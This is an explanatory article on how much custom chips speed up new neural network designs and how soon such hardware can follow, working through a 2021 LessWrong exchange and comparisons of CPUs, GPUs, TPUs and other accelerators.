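# Custom chips for new neural network designs: how large the speedups are and how soon the hardware can follow

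## What exactly is claimed, and what does a speedup figure measure?

A custom chip for machine learning is a processor designed to do one kind of computation faster or more cheaply than a general processor can. Google has run its own neural networks on such chips since the mid-2010s. It is less clear how much a custom chip could speed up a *new* kind of network, and how soon after the network's invention the chip could be available.

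A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training means running examples through the network and nudging the weights until the outputs improve. Inference means using the finished network to answer a request. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), but they put different demands on hardware. A training run may occupy many chips for weeks without anyone waiting for a particular step, while during inference someone is often waiting for the answer.

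A network's architecture specifies which calculations it performs, in what order, and which results feed into which. Convolutional networks (CNNs), long the standard design for images, slide small filters across a picture. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, compare each piece of a text with the other pieces. Retraining a network changes its weights but not the operations the chip has to perform, whereas a new architecture can require operations that existing chips do badly.

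A CPU is a general-purpose chip that can run any program but executes only a few instructions at a time. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Nvidia introduced the GPU in 1999 for graphics. *Acceleration Is Not All You Need* (2023) recounts how the GPU's value for AI became plain in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition competition. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has circuits fixed for one kind of task. Google's TPUs are ASICs for neural networks and can run many different ones. An accelerator is any chip built to run one class of computation faster or more cheaply than a general-purpose processor.

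Unlike the other chips, an FPGA lets its owner rewire its logic after manufacture by loading a new configuration. Nigam (2021) wrote in *Languages, Tools, and Techniques for Accelerator Design* that a programmer can rent a cloud machine with an FPGA and have a custom accelerator running within hours, while a new silicon chip takes months to build and fabricate. But Nigam compared the available languages for describing circuits to assembly code, a laborious way to program an ordinary computer.

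### The 2021 exchange

In June 2021 Google researchers published a paper in *Nature* on using machine learning to lay out chips. TechPowerUp's *AI-Designed Microchips Now Outperform Human-Designed Ones* (2021) described how a neural network places large blocks of circuitry on the chip one at a time and learns by trial and error which placements work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about forecasting AI, asked how important the work was in a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong titled *ML is now automating parts of chip R&D*.

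Kokotajlo guessed that it was not a big deal. Better layouts might improve training computation per dollar by 10% in the first year, then 5%, then 2.5%, as the easy gains ran out. If the gains kept halving each year, they would compound to a little over 20%. Design time might fall a lot, but Kokotajlo suspected that the real constraint was ramping up production.

An engineer who had worked on chip layout and CPU verification largely agreed about performance. In one of the paper's tests, the machine's layout cut a measure of signal delay from 47.6 in the human layout to 23.3, but power fell only from 3.74 to 3.59 watts and area hardly changed. The engineer doubted that this would make the chip even 1% faster in use, since shortening the wires does not help much if they were not limiting the chip's speed. The time saving impressed the engineer more. The paper reported that layouts took under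 six hours, compared with months for human teams.

The two ranges come from an answer by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose profile lists a technical post at Anthropic and a PhD in progress on software testing and verification. Hatfield-Dodds disclaimed being a hardware specialist but cited work with a Cornell team on tools for hardware design. Hatfield-Dodds argued that circuit design limits the use of FPGAs. If software could design circuits automatically, a compiler could turn a program into a layout of logic gates instead of instructions for an existing processor. This would shorten the wait before researchers could try custom hardware on a new design, which would matter more than training familiar networks faster, since TPUs already existed for those. "What is to transformers as TPUs are to CNNs?" Hatfield-Dodds asked, and put the possible gain at 10x to 1000x for novel tasks and 2x to 50x for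 existing workloads, with the caveat that large existing workloads seemed to be limited more by moving data between machines than by computing.

Kokotajlo asked where numbers like that came from. Had specialised hardware ever delivered 100x, and for neural networks in particular? Hatfield-Dodds replied with a chain of precedents:

- very good linear algebra software is about 1.5x faster than merely good software;
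- GPUs are 5x to 10x faster than CPUs for deep learning;
- TPUs are 15x to 30x faster than the CPU and GPU combination that Google had used before.

On this account, they gave a combined gain of 100x to 400x from naive CPU code to a good but not extremely specialised ASIC.

The product is about right, since 1.5 × 5 × 15 is roughly 113 and 1.5 × 10 × 30 is 450. But speedups can be multiplied only if each one uses the previous step's result as its baseline, and it is not clear that the TPU figure does. The multiplication is valid if the TPU was compared with a GPU, but if it was compared with a CPU, the GPU step has to be left out and the total drops to between 23x and 45x. "Naive" is also ambiguous, because the first speedup compares very good software with good software, and truly naive code can be far slower than either.

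Hatfield-Dodds's other reason was more theoretical. A chip whose physical structure matches the flow of data through a program can do things that no sequence of instructions can. The example was bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. For a list of 1,000 items, a CPU may need about 500,000 comparisons, one after another. A chip with a small compare-and-swap circuit between each pair of neighbouring memory cells can run half of these circuits at once, then the other half, and sort the list in about 1,000 steps. If 1,000 such rows are stacked into a grid and each list moves down one row per step, a sorted list comes out at every step, though each list still takes 1,000 steps to pass through.

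The single row's 500x speedup is over bubble sort, which no competent programmer would use to sort a long list on a CPU. Merge sort, a standard method, needs about 10,000 comparisons for the same list, so the row is about 10 times faster than merge sort if a step and a comparison take equally long. The grid's advantage is much larger, but it needs some 500,000 compare-and-swap circuits. Hatfield-Dodds acknowledged that Google's paper concerned only where to place the parts of a chip, and that matching a chip's logic to a program was a separate problem.

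One commenter rejected the extrapolation, arguing that the moves from CPU to GPU and from GPU to TPU both raised the same quantity, the "fraction of transistors which are dedicated to useful compute", which cannot exceed 100%. The commenter thought that less than a factor of ten remained. Whether that limit holds depends on where a chip's time and energy go, and on whether a better chip can also avoid work that this fraction does not account for.

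Hatfield-Dodds's reply, which began "We mostly agree", conceded more than its friendly tone suggests. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that TPUs were probably within about 4x of the practical optimum for what they do. For familiar tasks, perhaps one order of magnitude remained, mainly from building hardware for a specific model, and that gain was also limited. Hatfield-Dodds considered the interesting case to be getting hardware as good as a TPU within *days* of designing a new architecture, instead of the years it had taken, because speedups of 1,000x "over CPUs" were plausible.

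So the top of the 2x to 50x range had lost most of its support by the end of the conversation, at least for anyone who already owns a TPU. And the 1000x shrinks once the alternative is a GPU. On Hatfield-Dodds's own figure of 5x to 10x for GPUs over CPUs, a chip 1,000x faster than a CPU is 100x to 200x faster than a GPU. That would still be enormous. At the other end of the range, a chip only 10x faster than a CPU would barely beat a GPU, if it beat one at all. (A really strange network might run so badly on a GPU that the 5x to 10x does not apply, which is the best hope for the upper end of the claim.)

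The layout engineer expected much less. Kokotajlo asked for a median guess at how many years it would be before the latest AI models ran on specialised hardware, and how much faster that hardware would be than the hardware of the day. The engineer said the question was hard to answer concretely, but guessed three years and 2x. Kokotajlo pointed out that this was no better than the historical pace of improvement in chips.

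### Faster at what, and than what?

In the follow-up, Kokotajlo had also asked whether the ranges referred to computation per dollar or performance per dollar. Hatfield-Dodds accepted the summary as fair without choosing between them, and then cited only precedents about speed. This leaves the claim ambiguous, because "speedup" can refer to at least four quantities.

Throughput is the total work a system completes per second, over all its users. Response latency is the time one user waits for an answer. Performance per watt is throughput divided by electrical power, and performance per dollar is throughput divided by what the hardware costs to own or rent. A chip can improve one of these and worsen another, usually because of batching, in which the chip processes many requests together so that each read of the weights from memory serves all of them. Bigger batches raise throughput but can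 make every user wait longer.

An invented example shows how far the figures can spread. Suppose that three chips run the same network with well-written code:

| | CPU | GPU | New chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per batch | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Response latency | 100 ms | 20 ms | 40 ms |
| Throughput (answers per second) | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Power | 200 W | 500 W | 1,000 W |
| Rental price per hour | $0.50 | $2 | $5 |
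| Answers per dollar | 72,000 | 360,000 | 720,000 |

The new chip produces 100x as many answers per second as the CPU and 5x as many as the GPU. Its advantage over the GPU is 2.5x per watt and 2x per dollar. But the GPU returns each answer in half the time, so it is better for a user who cares only about the wait. Against a badly written CPU program that produces one answer per second, the new chip's speedup would be 1,000x. All these figures are correct, but they differ in the quantity measured and in the baseline, meaning the hardware and software used for comparison.

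Throughput and response latency conflict on real chips. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a GPU whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching data from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next level 200 to 350. Because of these delays and the overhead of launching each operation, the A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication. It gets close to the speed on its data sheet only when a multiplication is big enough to take about 100 microseconds. A network that chains 100 multiplications, each waiting for the one before, therefore needs at least 0.45 milliseconds when the matrices are tiny, and about 10 milliseconds when they are large enough to keep the chip busy. A custom chip that cut the 4.5 microseconds to 0.45 would be 10x faster on the chain with tiny matrices but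 might be no faster on the chain with large ones.

Data sheets are a poor guide for a related reason. They quote peak arithmetic speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) a chip could perform each second if nothing slowed it down. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that these figures are theoretical ceilings, and that they become less comparable as chip designs move away from the GPU and the TPU. The second problem matters more here because peak figures are least informative for chips built for unusual networks.

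Price can reverse a comparison between chips. *TPU InferenceX Full Steam*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, compared Google's Ironwood TPU with Nvidia GPUs at running language models. Over most of the range of speeds that a service might offer each user, the TPU did not beat the GPUs on raw performance, but over much of that range its lower hourly cost made up for its lower throughput. Which chip is faster also depends on how quickly each user must be served. At the slow end, with each user receiving 20 tokens (word fragments) per second, Ironwood led on throughput, at 9,364 tokens per second per chip against 8,903, or about 5% more.

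The 2021 claim combines three claims that need different evidence. Testing the claim about existing workloads (2x to 50x) requires comparing a custom chip with the best GPU or TPU available at the same time, both running well-tuned software. A CPU baseline would mostly measure gains that GPU users already have. Based on Hatfield-Dodds's later figures, the speedup should be below 10x.

The 10x to 1000x speedup claimed for novel networks should be measured against the same network on a GPU, after a serious effort to make it run well there. Which networks count as novel also changes over time. Hatfield-Dodds counted transformers as novel, but they have since become the workload that chip makers most want to serve.

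The remaining claim concerns lead time, the interval between a network design, or a decision to build for it, and working hardware. The estimate in the exchange was years for something like a TPU, and the imagined reduction was to days. The other two claims depend on lead time, because a chip that arrives three years after the design should be compared with the GPU on sale at that point.

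## Where does a specialised chip's advantage come from, and what limits it?

A CPU uses nearly all its energy to handle instructions, rather than to do the arithmetic they call for. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) gives figures for 28-nanometre chips. Adding two 32-bit integers takes 63 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). An ARM A-15 CPU uses more than 250,000 femtojoules to run one add instruction, about 4,000 times as much, because it also has to fetch and decode the instruction, supply the data and predict which instructions will come next. A chip that always performs the same operations in the same order needs almost none of this machinery.

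Using fewer bits per number also saves energy and space. On a 14-nanometre chip, an 8-bit addition takes 10 femtojoules and 4 square micrometres, while a 64-bit floating-point multiplication takes 5,000 femtojoules and 3,600 square micrometres. This comparison overstates the savings from using fewer bits, because multiplying is harder than adding, but a custom chip can use exactly as many bits as its task needs.

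A specialised chip gets most of its speed from running many circuits at once, and smaller circuits let more fit on the chip. Dally and colleagues designed an accelerator called Darwin for comparing DNA sequences. The innermost step of the comparison takes a CPU about 37 clock cycles and takes Darwin one. Darwin also has 4,096 units working on that step, each busy 98.5% of the time, which gives another factor of 4,034. Multiplying the two factors gives about 150,000x, the speedup they quote. The baseline is weak because the CPU code did not use vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers together. The factor of 37 is also a ratio of clock cycles, so it equals the ratio of times only if both chips run at the same clock rate.

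Darwin uses 3,100 femtojoules per step, while the CPU uses 81 million. Only 300 of Darwin's femtojoules go into the calculation, and the rest go into storing a 4-bit result in a small memory beside the unit that computes it.

Reading data takes more energy the farther it is stored from the arithmetic circuits. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* gives 50 femtojoules for reading one bit from an 8-kilobyte memory next to those circuits, about 700 for a 100-megabyte memory on the same chip, and 4,000 to 20,000 for separate memory chips. Even at the low end of that last range, fetching a 32-bit number takes 128,000 femtojoules, about 2,000 times the energy of the addition above. Accelerator designers therefore work hard to keep data close to where the chip will use it.

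### Laying out the circuit like the calculation

The sorting example from the 2021 exchange combines all of these savings with one more, from the arrangement of the circuits. Suppose a row of four cells, with its three compare-and-swap circuits, starts with the numbers 4, 3, 2, 1. In the first step, the outer two circuits each swap their pair, giving 3, 4, 1, 2. Then the middle circuit swaps the 4 and the 1, giving 3, 1, 4, 2. In the third step, the outer circuits swap their pairs again, giving 1, 3, 2, 4. In the fourth, the middle circuit swaps the 3 and the 2, giving 1, 2, 3, 4.

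A CPU running the same method has to load two numbers, compare them, and store them again if they were out of order, with an instruction for each action. In the row, a number travels only to the next cell, along a short wire. The chip needs no instructions or memory addresses because the wiring determines which numbers are compared.

Hackaday's *Sort Faster With FPGAs* (2016) describes a variant that sorts a list as it arrives. All the cells compare the new number with their contents at the same time, and the larger numbers shift down to make room. The list is in order as soon as the last number arrives, so sorting takes hardly any longer than delivering the data.

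Supplying data is a bigger problem for the grid of 1,000 rows, which needs a new list of 1,000 items at every step. If the items are 32-bit numbers and the chip runs a billion steps per second, the grid takes in 4 terabytes of data per second and outputs the same amount. Nvidia's H100 GPU can move only 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its memory. Unless the lists are already on the chip, most of the grid's half a million circuits would be idle much of the time.

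Darwin's units also pass results to their neighbours, as do the multipliers in Google's TPU, in a layout called a systolic array. So matrix multiplication has benefited for years from the advantage that Hatfield-Dodds illustrated with sorting. A new network could gain further from it only if its calculations pass data in a pattern that existing chips do not match.

### The part that does not speed up

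A custom circuit usually speeds up only part of a job. If that part takes up a fraction p of the original running time, and the circuit makes it s times faster, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole job:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a circuit makes 90% of a job 1,000x faster, the whole job runs only about 9.9x faster. The accelerated part shrinks to 0.09% of the original time, but the other 10% takes as long as before, so the speedup is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009). Even an infinitely fast circuit would speed up the job only 10x. To reach 100x overall, the 1,000x circuit would have to cover 99.1% of the job.

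A specialised chip can leave a large part of a neural network's work no faster. *Defying Moore*, an analysis in *Communications of the ACM*, broke down the time that two generations of Nvidia GPU spent training ResNet-50, a convolutional network for recognising images. Convolutions took 41% of the time on the V100 and 31% on the newer A100, while the share spent on batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, grew from 40% to 50%. A chip that did the convolutions instantly and everything else at the A100's speed would train this network only 1.45x faster than the A100.

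The usual solution is to change the algorithm. Standard programs for matching long stretches of DNA spend most of their time filtering, which quickly discards unpromising positions so that few need the slow comparison stage. Filtering depends on reading from external memory, which Darwin's fast comparison circuits don't speed up. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* estimates that custom hardware for the existing method would have been only 4x to 5x faster. Darwin spends 200x less time on filtering and passes 560x as many positions to the comparison stage. This would be very inefficient on a CPU, but Darwin's comparisons are 150,000x faster, so the overall speedup is more than 200x. Adjusted settings keep the results at least as sensitive.

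The possible speedup therefore depends partly on whether the designer is willing to change the network. If the network is fixed, Amdahl's law limits the speedup. Replacing its slow operations with ones that suit the chip may allow a much larger speedup, but the designer then has to show that the altered network is as good as the original.

### Waiting for memory

Arithmetic units can work only as fast as data reaches them. The roofline model turns this into a formula:

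speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

The last quantity, called arithmetic intensity, depends on the program. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a CPU that can perform a trillion operations per second and read 50 gigabytes per second. This CPU must perform 20 operations on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. A program that performs only two operations per byte runs at a tenth of the peak speed, and faster arithmetic would not speed it up.

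The two phases of running a language model fall on opposite sides of this line. While the model reads the user's prompt, it can process all the tokens together and use each weight many times. When it writes its answer, it has to produce tokens one at a time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this second phase at roughly one or two operations per byte for a single user, far too few to keep a GPU busy.

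A model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes. A chip that can read 8 terabytes per second can produce at most 2,000 tokens per second for one user, because it has to read every weight once for each token. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so each token needs 16 billion operations, and 2,000 tokens per second need 32 trillion. If the chip can do 1,000 trillion operations per second, it uses only about 3% of that capacity, and faster arithmetic would not raise the token limit.

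With a batch of 31 users, the chip produces up to 62,000 tokens per second in total, or at most 2,000 per user, which is about the limit of its arithmetic capacity. Besides the weights, the chip must also read a separate cache of intermediate results for each conversation. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) gives the dimensions of this cache for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the size in the example. The dimensions imply 131 kilobytes per token of conversation, or 2.1 gigabytes for a conversation of 16,384 tokens. With 31 such conversations, the chip must read about 71 gigabytes per step instead of 4, and its total output falls to about 3,500 tokens per second.

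Storing the weights on the chip raises the maximum speed for a single user, which batching cannot do. If arithmetic were then the only limit, one user could get 62,500 tokens per second, or 31x the old maximum. A real chip would be slower, since it still has to read the cache and run the network's layers one after another. But the 31x limit leaves room for a custom chip to gain more than 10x over a GPU, even on a familiar network, if speed is measured for one user.

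A model's weights are hard to fit in on-chip memory. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* put the largest practical on-chip memories at several hundred megabytes in 2020, so the 4-gigabyte model would have to be spread over roughly ten chips. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid external memory by filling very large chips with fast memory, but language models soon outgrew them and both companies had to add external memory later (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). A more radical option is to build the weights into the circuits, which saves space but means the model can't be changed.

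External memory is also improving, though more slowly than arithmetic. According to Ma and Patterson of Google, Nvidia's GPUs became 80x faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17x. Nvidia's Rubin generation has eight stacks of memory that can each deliver up to 2 terabytes per second. That would double the cap in the example to about 4,000 tokens per second without a custom chip.

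GPUs do not always reach the cap either. Chen timed models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user on four Nvidia GPUs. In the main test, the L4, a cheap GPU with slow memory, reached 81% of the speed that its memory bandwidth allowed. The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth but reached only 27% of its cap. Chen attributes this to the time the CPU takes to launch each of the many small programs, or kernels, that make up a step. That explains only part of the gap, because launching the kernels all together made the H100 just 1.26x faster, bringing it to about a third of the cap. A custom chip with memory no faster than the H100's, or better GPU software, might therefore speed up this task by up to 3x.

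### Better transistors or better design?

Chips also improve because factories learn to make smaller transistors, so gains from manufacturing can be mistaken for gains from design. Fuchs and Wentzlaff tried to separate the two in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019). They used the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how much performance a chip's size, power and transistors should allow. They divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement the model predicted, and called the result the chip specialisation return. If a new accelerator is twice as fast as the old one but the model predicts it should be four times as fast, its return is 0.5.

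They applied this measure to four kinds of work:

| Work | Hardware | Total improvement | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | ASICs | up to 64x | below 1 for the fastest chips |
| Game graphics | GPUs | 13x to 16x | 1.0x to 1.6x |
| Image recognition with CNNs | FPGAs | 24x on AlexNet, 9x on VGG-16 | up to 6x |
| Bitcoin mining | ASICs | 510x per unit of chip area | 1.7x |

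Even in Bitcoin mining, which computes one fixed function over and over and so should suit custom chips perfectly, most of the 510x improvement came from better transistors. They account for a factor of 307, and everything the designers did accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7. Fuchs and Wentzlaff explained on SIGARCH's blog that there are only so many good ways to turn a fixed calculation into a circuit. Once designers have found them, they depend on better manufacturing for further gains, like all other chip designers. The "wall" in the paper's title is the point at which transistors stop improving and custom chips have little left to gain.

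This is less discouraging for new networks than it sounds, because the 510x compares mining ASICs with earlier mining ASICs. Elsewhere, Fuchs and Wentzlaff put the best ASIC at about 600x the first one and 600,000x a CPU, so the first ASIC must have been some 1,000x better than the CPU per unit of area. They call this kind of gain a "non-recurring boost" from moving to a new type of hardware. A network that has never had its own chip has not yet had that boost. It would be moving from a GPU, though, whereas the 1,000x is measured from a CPU and includes the gains miners had already made with GPUs and FPGAs. The CNN results also suggest that newer fields have more to gain, since CNNs were the newest of the four fields and had the highest specialisation return.

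*Defying Moore* examines how far a better design can make up for worse transistors. It first estimates how much smaller transistors speed up a neural network, using a version of Amdahl's law that divides the work into three kinds. Going from a 12-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process makes arithmetic up to 14.5x faster, but it doesn't speed up work that is waiting on memory bandwidth, and it speeds up work held up by other delays only a little. A typical language model, which spends 64% of its time on arithmetic and 26% waiting for bandwidth, would run 2.9x faster overall.

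The article then describes Galileo, a 12-nanometre design specialised for neural networks, and compares it with two GPUs that have much smaller transistors:

| | Against the 7nm A100 | Against the 5nm H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference speed | 2.5x | 1.4x |
| Training speed | 2.2x | 1.1x |
| Inference per watt | 7x | 3.8x |
| Training per watt | 6x | 3.0x |

These are averages over a standard set of benchmarks, and the H100 was faster at training BERT, an early transformer. More importantly, Galileo's figures come from a simulation because nobody had built the chip, whereas the GPU figures come from real machines. The simulation cannot include problems that engineers find only after a chip is made. Most of the benchmark networks are also older types, such as CNNs for images, and none is a large language model writing answers one token at a time.

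Taken at face value, though, the results suggest how much room GPUs leave for specialised chips to do better. The article's estimate for language models implies that moving Galileo to the H100's 5-nanometre process would make it at most 2.6x faster, which would increase its lead in inference from 1.4x to about 3.6x. The same calculation for the A100 gives 5x. Both figures are close to Hatfield-Dodds's guess that TPUs were within about 4x of the practical optimum. They are also consistent with *The Accelerator Wall*, since a design can be a few times faster than a GPU even if few later designs improve on it much.

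### Is there a ceiling?

In the 2021 thread, one commenter argued that less than a factor of ten remained, because GPUs and TPUs already put most of their transistors to useful work. For matrix multiplication, the evidence is on the commenter's side. Nvidia's V100 has an instruction that performs 128 floating-point operations at once, so the cost of handling the instruction is spread over all of them. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* estimates that 77% of the energy goes into the arithmetic itself, and 87% for a later instruction that performs 1,024 integer operations. Removing all the overhead would therefore yield only about 1.3x or 1.15x as much arithmetic per joule. (Dally was Nvidia's chief scientist at the time, and had reason to like this conclusion.)

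A specialised chip also has to keep its useful transistors busy. The version of Galileo that beat the A100 by 2.5x has nearly the same peak arithmetic speed, 324 trillion operations per second against 312 trillion. In the simulation, it was faster because fewer of its arithmetic units were left waiting for data.

The commenter's measure is also a poor fit for memory. In EIE, an accelerator that Han, Dally and others built for neural networks with most of their weights removed, memory takes up more than 90% of the chip's area. Few of its transistors do arithmetic, but it works well because that memory keeps the weights on the chip, which uses about a hundredth of the energy of fetching them from outside. Memory access could still improve. Ma and Patterson estimate that putting processors right next to memory chips could give 2x to 5x the usual bandwidth per watt, and that building them into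 the memory chips could give 5x to 10x, though they think built-in processors are too hard to program for large language models.

Sorting chips also had room to improve. Neuroscience News' *Memristor-Based Hardware Achieves Breakthrough in Nonlinear Sorting* describes a chip that sorts numbers inside the memory cells storing them. It was up to 7.7x faster and 160x more energy-efficient than leading ASIC sorters. Those ASICs were already custom hardware, so someone counting their useful transistors would have expected little further gain.

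A specialised chip can also skip multiplications by zero. EIE stores only the 10% to 30% of weights that remain after pruning and multiplies only by those. A chip that also multiplies by the zeros does 3x to 10x more multiplications than necessary, even if all its arithmetic units are busy. CPUs are poor at skipping zeros because they need extra instructions to find the remaining weights, while EIE has a dedicated circuit for this.

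The argument is weakest for calculations that GPUs have no special circuits for. Dally and colleagues compared chips on two tasks, measuring the work done per second per watt:

| | CPU | GPU | FPGA | ASIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (images) | 9.9 | 70.6 | 10.8 | 150 |
| DNA comparison (millions of cells) | 10.7 | 256 | 977 | 16,279 |

The ASIC leads the GPU by 64x on DNA comparison but by only 2.1x on image recognition, and Dally and colleagues attribute even that smaller lead to the type of memory attached to each chip. As a rule of thumb, a slide from Stanford's parallel computing course CS149 (2025) lists GPUs as about 10x more efficient than a general processor, TPUs as about 20x and ASICs that cannot be reprogrammed as 100x to 1000x. Those figures would put a fixed ASIC 10x to 100x ahead of a GPU, but the slide's established examples are jobs like video decoding, and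 it lists neural networks only as "future?".

The 64x figure is probably too high, because the GPU program took one day to write and the FPGA version took two months. Nobody knows how much faster the GPU program would be after two months of work. Dally and colleagues also argue that a GPU with one added instruction for this calculation would be as efficient as the ASIC. If so, a new kind of network might no longer need a custom chip once a GPU maker decided to support it, though its users would have to wait for the next GPU.

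## How much have custom chips gained on the networks they were built for?

By 2010, researchers had claimed in print that GPUs ran certain programs 10x to 1000x faster than CPUs, the same range Hatfield-Dodds later gave for novel networks. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, ran 14 common computations on an Nvidia GTX280 GPU and an Intel Core i7-960 CPU, with code tuned for each chip. The GPU was only 2.5x faster on average.

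| Computation | Earlier claim for GPUs | With both sides tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation | 114x | 5x |
| Option pricing | 50x | 1.8x |
| Multiplying by a matrix that is mostly zeros | 50x | 1.9x |
| Fourier transform | 40x | 3x |
| Histograms | 40x | 1.8x |

The earlier studies used other chips, but Lee and colleagues attribute much of the difference to weak baselines. Many of those studies compared tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code. The data sheets alone make a 114x speedup look implausible for fluid simulation, which is limited by memory bandwidth. The GTX280 could read 141 gigabytes per second and the CPU 32, so faster memory accounts for a speedup of about 4.4x.

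Only one of the 14 computations ran more than 10x faster on the GPU than on the CPU. That one, a test for collisions between simulated objects, ran 14.9x faster because it could use the GPU's circuit for looking up surface textures. The CPU was faster at two of the computations, including sorting.

All twelve authors worked for Intel, which made the CPU. The blogger mrb objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that the GPU was two years old and the CPU recent. That is a fair complaint, but a GPU twice as fast would only have raised the average to 5x. The test also favoured the GPU by leaving out the time needed to copy data to and from its memory. HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010) reported on a Georgia Tech study from the same year, which also found that careful tuning of the CPU code removed most of the GPU's lead on three scientific computations.

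### Google's first TPU

Google began using its first TPU in 2015, for inference only. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared it with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same period. The comparison used six Google networks, which represented 95% of the inference work in its data centres. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every value in one layer feeds into every value in the next. Two were LSTMs, which read a sequence step by step and carry a summary of it forward, and two were CNNs.

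| Network | Share of TPU work | GPU over CPU | TPU over CPU | TPU over GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 61% with MLP1 | 2.5x | 41.0x | 16.7x |
| MLP1 | | 0.3x | 18.5x | 60.0x |
| LSTM0 | 29% with LSTM1 | 0.4x | 3.5x | 8.0x |
| LSTM1 | | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.0x |
| CNN0 | 5% with CNN1 | 1.6x | 40.3x | 25.4x |
| CNN1 | | 2.7x | 71.0x | 26.3x |
| Geometric mean | | 1.1x | 14.5x | 13.2x |
| Mean weighted by use | | 1.9x | 29.2x | 15.3x |

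The speeds are per chip. (A K80 card holds two GPU chips, and the comparison uses one of them.)

These results show that the 30x TPU figure in the 2021 chain of precedents is relative to a CPU. On these networks, the step from CPU to GPU gained only 1.1x to 1.9x, rather than the chain's 5x to 10x, so the whole chain comes to between 22x and 44x, even with the 1.5x for better software. Hatfield-Dodds's total of 100x to 400x is therefore several times too high for Google's inference work. GPUs may have had a bigger lead over CPUs in training, where nobody is waiting for an answer.

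The TPU's lead in this comparison depended heavily on the limit on response time. MLP0's developers required 99% of answers to arrive within 7 milliseconds. To stay near that limit, the CPU and GPU had to run batches of 16, while the TPU could run batches of 200. The GPU then produced 13,461 answers per second and the TPU 225,000, which gives the 16.7x in the table. With batches of 64, the GPU produced 36,465 answers per second, but its response time rose to 8.3 milliseconds. If the developers had accepted the extra 1.3 milliseconds, the TPU's lead would have been between 6x and 8x.

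The TPU also used a simpler number format, multiplying 8-bit integers while the CPU and GPU worked in floating point. Google had written efficient 8-bit CPU code for just one of the networks, which ran about 3.5x faster with it. If the other five had gained as much, the TPU's average lead over the CPU would have been 4x to 8x instead of 14.5x to 29.2x. The K80 had no fast 8-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia soon added it. Jouppi and colleagues mention a newer Nvidia GPU, the P40, with a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's 92 trillion. But the P40 had smaller transistors and still drew 250 watts, compared with 75 for the TPU.

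LSTM1 ran no faster on the TPU than on the GPU because the TPU spent most of its time waiting for weights. To keep its multipliers busy, the TPU had to do about 1,350 operations for every byte of weights it read, but LSTM1 required only 96. The TPU's memory bandwidth was only 34 gigabytes per second, about a fifth of the K80's. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that with the K80's type of memory, the TPU would have been two to three times as fast on average, and 30 to 50 times as fast as the CPU and GPU.

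The TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the GPU server. The advantage rises to 25 to 29 times if we exclude the power used by the host CPUs, which any accelerator needs.

For 2015 hardware, 2x to 50x was a good estimate of the gain from a custom chip. The TPU's lead over a GPU ranged from nothing to 60x, depending on the network. But that GPU had no dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, which Nvidia has built into its data-centre GPUs since the V100.

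### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, announced in 2026, is OpenAI's first chip, designed with Broadcom for running language models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compared it with much stronger rivals, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 Blackwell GPU systems. The comparison used SemiAnalysis's public benchmark InferenceX, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Anyone can download the three models tested: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion weights, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1, with 670 billion, and Kimi K2.5, with a trillion.

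| | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak throughput per kilowatt | 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.5x |
| Reduction in response latency | 1.7x | 3.6x | 3.4x |
| Fastest speed for one user | 2.7x | 4.1x | 3.8x |
| Throughput per kilowatt at the Nvidia system's fastest speed | 53.7x | 104.3x | 56.1x |

The DeepSeek column contains both 1.7x and 104.3x for the same two systems running the same model because the gain depends on how fast each user gets an answer. At peak throughput, with large batches, Jalapeño processes 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt and the GB300 processes 11,781, a ratio of 1.7. Answering each user faster requires smaller batches, which lower total throughput. At the GB300's fastest speed in this test, 169 tokens per second for each user, its throughput is 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, or 1% of its peak.

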